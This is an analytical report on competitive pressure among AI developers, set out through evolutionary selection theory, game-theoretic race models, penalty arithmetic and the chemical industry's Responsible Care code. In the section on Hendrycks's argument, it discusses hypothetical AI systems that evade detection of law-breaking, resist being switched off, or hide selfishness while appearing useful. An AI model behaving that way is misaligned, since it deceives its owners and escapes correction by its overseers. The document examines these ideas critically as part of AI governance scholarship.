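# Regulation, international agreements and competitive selection among AI developers

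## What does it mean to say that AI developers are under selection?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, investors, staff and computing power, and the states where they operate compete for economic and military advantage. The competition is sharpest among frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. A common worry is that this competition rewards haste. A developer that holds a model back for months of extra testing may fall behind a rival that releases at once, even if the people running both companies would prefer a slower pace. Legislators, campaigners and some of the companies have proposed laws, public commitments and treaties to offset this pressure. How effective these measures can be depends on how the pressure works and whether it also affects which measures governments and companies adopt, enforce and keep.

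One description of the pressure on AI developers comes from evolutionary biology, where selection is a process in which variants pass on their features and succeed at different rates, so that some features become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. A selection pressure is anything in the environment that makes one variant systematically more successful than another. Dan Hendrycks applied the idea to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and concluded that competition will probably favour AI systems that spread to the detriment of people. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that people choose which AI systems to keep, much as breeders choose animals, and that this guided selection need not produce selfish machines. Their dispute is mostly about AI models. Whether AI companies are under selection is a separate question,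 and a more pressing one for law and diplomacy.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation). The variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success, or fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the make-up of the population changes.

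Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and wrote that cultural transmission would work as well as genes. His principles also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still come to dominate. Similarly, every AI company may grow in an expanding market while the slower-growing companies, and their ways of working, make up a shrinking share of the industry.

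Because the principles are so general, Lewontin extended them to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its features, from molecules to ecosystems. He also warned that biologists had accepted selection of units other than the individual organism on very little direct evidence. Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle inside the cell suppresses its normal counterpart, but a mould that carries only the mutant dies, so selection among whole moulds limits the mutant's spread. Similarly, a business practice could help a company against its rivals while harming the country that hosts them all.

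### Models, companies, states and rules

Applying the principles to AI requires identifying what is copied and what succeeds, which may be different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which make copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact with their environment as cohesive wholes and determine, by how well they do, how much copying occurs. A company is an interactor, while its release policy is closer to a replicator because rivals can imitate it.

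| Level | What varies | What rivals or successors copy | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Abilities, behaviour, cost | Learned parameters, designs, training data and methods | Wide use, and a place in the ancestry of later models |
| Companies | Products, speed of release, safety practice | Visible practices of successful firms | Enough revenue or investment to continue and grow |
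| States | AI policy, industry, military strength | Policies and institutions | Wealth, power and survival |
| Rules | Strictness, scope, enforcement | Legal texts, standards and habits of enforcement | Adoption elsewhere, real enforcement, and survival of attempts at repeal |

Models meet the conditions for selection most easily. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language account of his work with Friederich, Maarten Boudry (2025) grants that GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini supply the variation, that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 form a line of descent, and that the market eliminates unsuccessful models. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch has ancestors, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. But Boudry and Friederich note that improvements also pass between competing lineages, especially where companies publish their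 models, and that the theory of natural selection explains less as this borrowing increases.

A firm keeps its practices from year to year, and other firms imitate them. This is enough to count as inheritance in Lewontin's account of selection, even though companies have no offspring in the ordinary sense. The inheritance is loose, however, because a firm can copy a rival's release schedule without copying whatever made the schedule work.

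The concept of selection fits states poorly. Boudry and Friederich class empires and human societies as marginal cases of selection. Some grow faster than others because of real differences between them, but they have no clear acts of reproduction. There are also few states, and they rarely disappear. When a government loosens its AI policy because a rival has done so, it is usually responding to an incentive.

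Rules vary, and legislators copy them. Hendrycks lists legal systems among the things that evolve, and says that the fairer and more efficient ones tend to survive. He offers no evidence for that, and a rule might equally spread because it suits the companies that must obey it.

### How a market can select firms that do not calculate

Economists were applying selection to companies long before modern AI. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) began with a problem in the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Under uncertainty, each action a firm could take has a range of possible outcomes, and these ranges overlap. One plan may have both a higher average return and a greater risk of ruin than another. Neither plan can then be said to "maximise profit", so the instruction to maximise cannot guide the firm's choice.

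Alchian's solution was to look at results instead of reasoning. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. Success is relative, just as the fastest runner in a race wins even if all the runners loaf. He gave the example of thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can still predict where the traffic will be after a day. Moving the petrol to another road changes the pattern of traffic, even though no traveller changes course.

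Alchian also gave a commercial example in which wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs and a better chance of survival, so the average firm still comes to use less labour. Interviews with managers would not reveal this change. Alchian treated imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

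Luck plays a large part in this account. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its players are back to even, and after ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long run of success therefore says little about skill unless we know how many players started. Alchian added that the greater the uncertainty, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful. AI development is highly uncertain, so a leading developer may have got there by taking the same kind of gamble that ruined others.

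Sidney Winter, another economist, objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour persists and spreads. If a firm hits on the right practice by accident, its imitators may not know what to copy. Winter also observed that selection is weak when competition is weak. Both points apply to AI. There are few frontier developers, so chance plays a larger part, and investors who cover a company's losses for years can postpone Alchian's test. In the meantime, such a company's survival depends on raising money, so impressing investors matters as much as pleasing customers.

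### Selection and adaptation

Alchian distinguished between firms that adapt to their environment and an environment that "adopts" firms. An actor adapts when it changes its own behaviour in response to incentives. Selection can occur without any such change, because more successful actors replace or outgrow the rest. The two usually happen together. A company that imitates a rival's faster release schedule is adapting, and its imitation also makes the faster schedule more common.

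The Price equation, a general formula from evolutionary theory to which Hendrycks appeals, separates the two exactly. Let z be some feature of a firm, for instance the share of its budget that it spends on safety, and let w be the factor by which the firm grows over a period. A bar marks an average over the industry, counting each firm by its size:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The left side is the change in the industry's average share of spending that goes to safety. The first term on the right is selection, which is negative if firms that spend a larger share on safety grow less. The second is adaptation, the change that firms make in their own shares, weighted by their growth. In a made-up example, three firms with equal budgets spend 10, 20 and 30 per cent on safety, and their budgets then change by factors of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. If no firm changes its share, the average still falls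 from 20 per cent to 16.7. The average would fall by the same amount if all three grew equally and each cut its share by 3.3 percentage points.

The average alone does not distinguish these cases, and they call for different responses. If managers cut safety spending in response to incentives, because it costs them money, a fine, a subsidy or a good argument may persuade them to restore it. Selection, however, replaces firms whose managers do not change their minds. If the cautious firm is shrinking because it is cautious, persuading its managers to stay cautious only preserves its disadvantage, and persuading one rival to be cautious creates a second shrinking firm. A remedy has to change the conditions under which firms grow, for the rivals as well as the cautious firm.

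Adaptation is also faster than selection. A board can reverse a safety policy in an afternoon, whereas selection works only as companies grow and decline. With so few frontier developers, most year-to-year changes in their conduct are probably adaptation, including by managers who expect to be overtaken if they do nothing. In a military example from Hendrycks, commanders estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they give the weapons more freedom, and a certainty of losing the war if only the enemy does so. They may rationally take the risk, so the prospect of defeat can change how all states behave even if none is destroyed.

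### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks begins by describing how competition pushes companies and armed forces to hand work to AI. AI is cheaper and faster than people, so those that refuse to use it fall behind. At first, human overseers check the results. After months or years in which the AI needs no correction, these organizations drop the checks to save money, set the AI open-ended goals, and give it the means to pursue them, such as bank accounts or the power to hire and fire.

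Hendrycks then argues that AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal, meet Lewontin's conditions. There will be many of them, because different owners want different things. Later ones will resemble earlier ones, through copying, modification or imitation. Some will spread further than others. He infers that selection is certain to occur and that only its intensity is in doubt. The intensity depends on how fast AI systems change, how much they vary, and how hard their owners compete.

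Hendrycks uses history to support the stronger claim that selection may become a dominant force in AI development, even though people also design these systems deliberately. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later system, learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models acquired abilities that their makers had not planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had extracted bomb-making instructions from it. At each stage developers accepted less transparency in return for better performance. This history is fair evidence of how developers behave under competition, but weaker evidence of what the models themselves are inclined to do.

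Hendrycks's claim about selfishness concerns the models. He calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. He compares an agent told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can do everything the first can and more, so on average it should do better for its owner, and other owners will copy it. Likewise, an AI that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. He thinks the mechanisms that sustain altruism in nature offer little protection, because reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer in return, and kinship would lead AI systems to favour one another.

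Hendrycks acknowledges that his argument is conditional on competition. He writes that unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent competitive struggles and thwart natural selection. He closes by urging companies and nations to cooperate and by recommending several technical and institutional remedies. On his account, then, the outcome depends on how strong competitive pressure remains.

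### The objection from domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but they reply that those conditions don't specify who does the selecting, and that the resulting traits depend on this. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet most breeds are meek because breeders kill aggressive dogs or refuse to breed from them. Biologists call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that definition AI is domesticated, since people decide which models to build, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a minimal definition of selection to show that it is present, and a narrower one, blind selection, to predict selfishness.

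Boudry and Friederich deny that a ruthless market makes the selection blind. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers value safety and regulators insist on it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also grew safer over the decades. These cases show that competition can reward safety, but both industries had demanding regulators, and Boudry and Friederich say the result depends on consumer preferences, regulation and liability. They also grant that AI is harder to regulate than aviation or nuclear power, because it has too many uses for anyone to list the ways it could fail, and its engineers do not understand it as they understand a reactor. They do not use "domesticated" to mean safe, since an army could deliberately breed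 a lethal system.

Heylighen (2026) supports their view of models in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Living things must constantly maintain themselves, and evolution has given them a drive to do so. Language models produce outputs for others and take their goals from the user's prompt, so in Heylighen's view they lack any inborn motive to preserve themselves or dominate.

Hendrycks anticipated the breeding objection in an appendix, answering that breeders compete too and that "most artificial selection choices are a function of competition". A developer who removes a profitable but dangerous trait may lose to one who keeps it, and once a society depends on a system, it is often too late to select against it. Boudry responds that not even a hostile government wants weapons that disobey it. This is a good response where the trait would hurt the owner, but a weaker one where the harm falls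 on other people or the owner cannot see it. Hendrycks notes that merely appearing useful can be enough to get an AI adopted. Boudry and Friederich object that a model which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, and that no one has explained how the trait would build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. Their argument is stronger on how selfish models would originate, as long as people keep control of which systems get built. They agree that the danger would be grave if AI systems came to copy themselves without supervision, or to "go feral".

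In a later round of the debate, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that AI has many selectors with different aims, and that markets can select for speed of release over safety. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people is still breeding, as it was when countless farmers shaped medieval crops, and that harm from such breeding comes from human motives like profit. This may be right as an account of evolution, but it changes little for a regulator, because breeders competing for profit can still produce a result that few of them wanted.

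### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had reached so extreme a conclusion, a probability of doom above 80 per cent, without a formal model of the kind common in both biology and economics. Cowen wanted any such model to include the fact that people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as when users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He also wanted it to include people's ability to set terms for an AI as an employer does for an employee, rewarding good work and withdrawing investment from a system that shirks.

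Hendrycks could answer that the Price equation formally states his position, and that a system which pleases its user may do so at a stranger's expense. The first answer is weak because the equation is an accounting identity. It shows how selection and adaptation add up but doesn't specify how strongly any trait affects success. Cowen's contracts work only to the extent that the person paying can judge what the AI has done. Cowen's complaint is still a valid objection to the forecast's confidence, since nobody can derive a figure like 80 per cent from three conditions that dog breeding also satisfies. Formal models of AI races exist, but they treat developers as the players and address a different question from Cowen's.

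### What survives for companies

Much of the argument applies to companies without any premise about selfish machines. Developers differ in caution, they imitate whatever seems to work, and they grow at different rates. The domestication objection is also weaker for companies. Customers, investors and governments each reward certain traits in an AI company, but none of them decides which companies exist the way a breeder decides which dogs mate. A company must also cover its costs, find someone who will, or close, so it has to maintain itself in roughly the sense that Heylighen says language models do not.

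Lewontin's conditions imply that some practices will spread among AI developers, but not that reckless ones will. Cautious developers lose ground if caution slows them and customers do not reward it. But if customers, insurers or courts penalize failures heavily enough, careless developers lose ground instead, as happened among airlines. The strength of selection is also uncertain, because there are few companies, their success depends heavily on luck, and investors may keep funding a losing one for a long time.

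Governments come closest to selecting deliberately among AI companies. They can change the conditions in which companies grow without changing managers' opinions, just as moving the petrol would change which of Alchian's travellers could keep going. But governments have rivals too, and the companies they regulate can offer or withhold money and votes. This raises the questions of whether a rule can change what succeeds, so that developers are no longer at a disadvantage for being careful, and what determines which rules succeed.

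## How large must a penalty be before careful developers win?

How much a rule must change developers' earnings to make care more profitable than cutting corners depends on how the rivals' choices interact. Work on AI races often uses two cases from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both took care. In a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, each player does best by matching the other, whether the other takes care or cuts corners.

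*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes when a developer has reason to be careful. The developer estimates how likely its rival is to be careful, then compares what it would gain on average from care and from carelessness. Five changes favour care: more trust in the rival, a larger gain when both are careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a larger loss when both are careless. A fine for carelessness reduces the gain from exploiting a careful rival and increases the loss when both are careless. Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Trust alone can solve a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma played once, a developer has no reason to be careful even if it is certain that its rival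 will be.

Heads of AI companies sometimes describe their situation as a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements don't bind either company, so they are weak evidence of what it would do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. While the risk is small compared with the profit from further progress, each firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is large, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. The remedy can therefore change during the race, from altering the firms' payoffs early on to assuring each firm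 later that its rival will stop.

### A race between teams of unequal skill

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

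Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, one of n teams can raise its chance of winning by ε/μ if it lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε. Each extra win is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and the added risk to those wins reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so with five teams, each takes only two-fifths of the precautions it would take with two.

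The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these probabilities of disaster at μ = 1, where dropping every precaution is worth as much in the race as the widest possible gap in skill:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

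More teams usually make a race more dangerous. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also links more competitors to more danger, in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

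In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance is always safest, because a leader who knows that the runner-up is close will cut precautions to stay ahead. But full information is safer than private information when enmity is low and there is little return to skill, as the last row of the table shows.

This result concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, whereas Fudenberg and Koh study knowledge of whether a rival has stopped, which mostly helps. If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, the race ends no later than a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to go on. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster, since neither expects the other to notice its restraint in time. When each firm strongly suspects that its rival would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of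 trust, somewhat faster detection can even do harm, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. A disclosure law could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on whether it reveals how advanced a developer is or whether the developer is keeping to a limit.

### Careless practice spreading by imitation

Developers in the models of the computer scientist The Anh Han and his collaborators copy whoever is doing better, whereas the teams modelled by Armstrong and colleagues calculate their best choices. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing through W steps towards a prize B. A safe developer pays a cost c at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1, finishing in W/s steps. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers who finish together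 split it. At every step, the two developers also share a small market benefit b in proportion to their speeds.

A developer that ignores safety at every step faces a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it ignores safety at half the steps, the probability is p/2. Each developer in the population follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or a conditional strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move.

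The simulations typically involve 100 developers. From time to time, one developer compares its average earnings per step with another's and switches to the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly earnings influence imitation. If β = 0.1 and the other developer earns 10 units more, the chance of switching is 73 per cent. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, and none of them goes bankrupt.

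When the prize is very large, b and c hardly affect the comparison. Average earnings per step, in units of B/W, are then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer earns | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe developers split the prize after W steps. A safe developer facing an unsafe one loses the race and gets nothing. If the unsafe winner escapes disaster, it takes the whole prize in fewer steps, so it earns s per step.

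Two bounds follow from the table. Developers as a group do better when all are safe if 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/s. To find which strategy imitation favours, Han and colleagues compare the chance that one unsafe developer converts a safe population with the chance that one safe developer converts an unsafe population. In a large population, imitation favours the strategy that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. It therefore favours safety if 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

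Between these bounds, developers would all earn more if all were careful, yet carelessness spreads. With a speed advantage of s = 1.5, the bounds are p = 0.33 and p = 0.78. Below the lower bound, the group earns more if all are careless, and carelessness spreads. Above the upper bound, disaster is so likely that care spreads without any rule. The conditional strategy doesn't change the bounds, because a developer that starts out careful against a careless rival has already fallen behind. More competitors raise the upper bound, because a single careless developer is enough to beat all the careful ones. With five developers and the same speed advantage, it rises to 0.94.

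In a very long race, the distant prize matters less than the benefit from each step. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of detection, carelessness gives developers a higher average income than the conditional strategy until p reaches 0.5, but imitation favours the conditional strategy from p = 0.25. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking between those two values, but they count only developers' earnings as social welfare and leave out harm to anyone else.

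### A worked penalty

The following arithmetic is this report's own and adds a penalty to a simplified version of Han and colleagues' model, with a large prize and only the two unconditional strategies. Let s = 1.5 and p = 0.5, well inside the dilemma region. In units of B/W per step, a safe developer earns 0.5 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 0.75 against a safe rival and 0.375 against an unsafe one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both earn more if both are safe than if both are unsafe.

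Now suppose that an authority charges unsafe developers an expected penalty f at every step. Against an even mix of rivals, care earns more if 0.5 + 0 > (0.75 − f) + (0.375 − f), so the penalty must exceed 0.3125. The game changes in stages as the penalty rises:

| Expected penalty per step | Best reply to a careful rival | Best reply to a careless rival | What imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|
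| Below 0.25 | Carelessness | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 0.25 to 0.3125 | Care | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 0.3125 to 0.375 | Care | Carelessness | Care |
| Above 0.375 | Care | Care | Care |

A penalty of 0.25 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Above that, the more a developer trusts its rival to be careful, the smaller the penalty needed to make it careful too. At 0.30, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 60 per cent likely to be careful. At 0.35, a 20 per cent chance is enough.

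An unsafe developer finishes in W/1.5 steps, so a penalty of 0.3125B/W per step adds up to about 21 per cent of the prize over the race. The terms left out make little difference. Including them raises the threshold from 31.3 to 31.6 units per step with values that Han and colleagues often use (b = 4, c = 1, B = 10,000, W = 100).

These are expected penalties, and the fine must be larger if some violations go unnoticed. If the authority detects half of them, the fine must double, to 0.625. If it detects one in ten, the fine must be 3.125. A developer ruined by its own disaster may also be unable to pay. If the authority collects only after the race, half of the careless developers in this example have nothing left, so the fine must double again. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that a company may give too little weight to catastrophes when its ability to pay caps its losses.

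In general, the penalty f must exceed [3s(1 − p) − 1]/4. A larger speed advantage s calls for a larger penalty, which reaches 0.5 at s = 2 and p = 0.5. A greater risk of disaster p calls for a smaller one, because disaster already reduces the payoff from carelessness. At s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.48 at p = 0.35 to 0.09 at p = 0.7. Carelessness is therefore hardest to deter when each developer has a fair chance of avoiding disaster. With five developers instead of two, the threshold falls only from 0.31 to 0.30. But each careful developer's share of the prize is smaller, so the penalty rises from about 60 per cent to 150 per cent of what each would earn if all were careful.

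No regulator knows s, p or B precisely, so regulators can use these figures to judge the rough scale of a fine but not to set its amount. Han and colleagues include a chance that an unsafe developer is found out and loses its market benefit for that step. In a short race with a large prize, this loss changes neither bound, even if it continues for every later step. A penalty tied to current revenue may therefore do little when developers are competing for something much larger, which is relevant to judging the fines in actual AI laws.

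### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

A later version of the model adds punishments and rewards between developers. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets a careful developer slow down a careless rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but doing so also slows the careful developer. Even if punishment slows both developers equally and is strong enough to stop them completely, imitation favours punishers over careless developers throughout the dilemma region. This is surprising because in ordinary social dilemmas, such as sharing the cost of a public good, punishment promotes cooperation only when it harms the punisher much less than the one punished.

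Strong punishment has a drawback when the risk is low, because developers as a group then do better by being careless, and an efficient sanction suppresses carelessness anyway. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards avoid the problem, but they help in the dilemma region only if they add more speed to the careful recipient than they take from the giver. With s = 1.5, a reward that adds 1 unit of speed to the recipient and takes 0.5 from the giver lowers the risk at which rewarders outcompete careless developers from 0.78 to 0.67. Rewarders remain rare, because a careful developer does better by accepting rewards without giving any. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when the risk is unknown, and that sanctions are stronger when it is clearly high.

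Voluntary pledges offer a way around this uncertainty. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers can agree before the race to act safely, and the agreement holds only if both accept. A developer that refuses can take risks without punishment, but a rival that was willing to pledge will then act unsafely too. A developer that pledges and then cuts corners is punished by its partner or by an outside institution. This produces more safety in the dilemma region than punishment alone, without restricting low-risk innovation. The authority does not need to know p or s, but it does need to recognise a broken pledge, which is easier in a model where every move is visible than when companies cannot see their rivals' testing.

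Developers also differ in influence. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the race on networks in which each developer competes with its neighbours. On a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the outcome hardly changed. On scale-free networks, where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour fell across almost all conditions. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence the whole population by targeting a well-chosen minority. But their simulations contain 100 to 1,024 developers, and there are so few real frontier developers that one firm's decision may matter more than any long-run average. The models also make every developer either safe or unsafe, whereas real companies can make smaller changes, such as cutting a testing period by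 a week. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this work, acknowledges this limitation.

### People and language models playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online test of whether people respond to risk as these models predict. Participants played in pairs as rival companies, and the analysis included 338 of them. A safe choice moved a participant forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The leader won 100 units, but the probability of losing everything grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

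Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They found no significant difference, and participants often chose the unsafe option even at 90 per cent. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The clearest pattern, which came from unplanned analyses, was that participants were more likely to choose unsafe after their rival had done so. For a participant who had just played safe and was level with the rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. The main coefficient for race position was significant in only one of the two fullest statistical models. None of these results isolates a cause, because each choice depends on the whole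 history of the race.

If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, visible evidence that rivals are complying may change behaviour more than a larger penalty would. This inference is tentative because the participants were recruited from an online platform to play a short game, and the threat was a private setback that only winners faced, not a fine.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven language models on the same game, in races with two to five players. Some models recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Relabelling the possible answers sometimes changed their choices, even though the game was unchanged. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play also responded differently to rivals and to risk. Such simulations therefore cannot yet reliably predict how developers would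 respond to a penalty.

### Losses to outsiders and the size of the prize

In the basic model of Han and colleagues, only the careless developer suffers from its disaster. Askell and colleagues give several reasons to expect harm to third parties as well. For instance, errors in risk-assessment software bought by courts harm people accused of crimes, and a failure in a critical system could affect much of society. Adding such losses to the simplified model lowers the bound at which care is better for everyone, but not the bound at which care spreads, since developers do not bear outsiders' losses. Suppose s = 1.5 and each careless developer's disaster causes outsiders a loss equal to the whole prize. The dilemma region then begins at p = 0.11 instead of 0.33. If the loss is ten times the prize, the region begins below 0.02. Much of the regulation that seems excessive when only developers'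 earnings are counted is then justified.

Han and colleagues tested whether developers would be more careful if a disaster hit all of them. Making careful developers share the loss did not change the bounds for a short race, because a careful developer that loses the race has almost nothing left to lose.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gains almost everything, but a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, ruins both. Each player expects to bear the cost of ruin whether it leads or follows, so that cost cancels out of the decision, and even the risk of an enormous catastrophe does not delay deployment. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

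Tan's conclusion depends on the rival racing ahead regardless. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that a large enough risk turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which mutual restraint is stable. Their players choose before the race begins, so one player's restraint can still affect what the other does. The two analyses differ on whether a developer that holds back makes disaster less likely, or only makes it more likely that someone else causes it.

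Tan proposes two remedies. Sharing the prize can close the suicide region. If a catastrophe costs each player D, a private liability of 2D also closes it, because 2D is the combined cost to both players. Tan concedes that nobody could collect this liability after an existential catastrophe, but argues that it would still deter developers, who cannot know in advance whether a failure will be survivable. The deterrent effect is doubtful for a company whose assets are far smaller than 2D, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's analysis with a voluntary scheme that would use money from the race's surplus to speed up safety research.

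Prize-sharing greatly reduces the penalty needed because much of the pressure to neglect safety comes from the assumption that the winner takes everything. In the worked example, if second place earns a quarter of the prize, the penalty needed for imitation to favour careful developers falls from 0.31 to about 0.09. Markets may share the prize without any scheme. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and face clearer regulation, and that these advantages may outweigh those of being first. They add that AI development may have no finish line. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social context of AI development.

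Developers act on the prize they expect. A developer that believes AGI will bring lasting dominance may race as if the winner takes everything, even if the market later turns out to have room for several firms. A penalty large enough for an ordinary market would then be too small.

The models also depend on someone to impose the penalty. In most of them, a careful rival or an outside institution sees the violation and acts on it, and has no incentive to ignore it. In some others, regulators are players with their own interests. When an industry punishes its own members, the firms that must report and sanction violations also compete for the prize.

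## Has self-regulation held back competing firms in other industries?

Chemical companies had a strong reason to police one another after December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one company from another. A careful company could therefore suffer for a rival's accident. In 1989 the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made its members adopt a code of conduct called Responsible Care.

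Nuclear operators and molecular biologists also tried to restrain themselves, apparently with more success. They differed from the chemical companies in who checked their conduct, what a violator stood to lose, and how much money was at stake.

### A code without penalties

Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not set the results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to work continually at reducing waste, but it could decide by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

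Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent violators, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The approach was lenient partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on each other.

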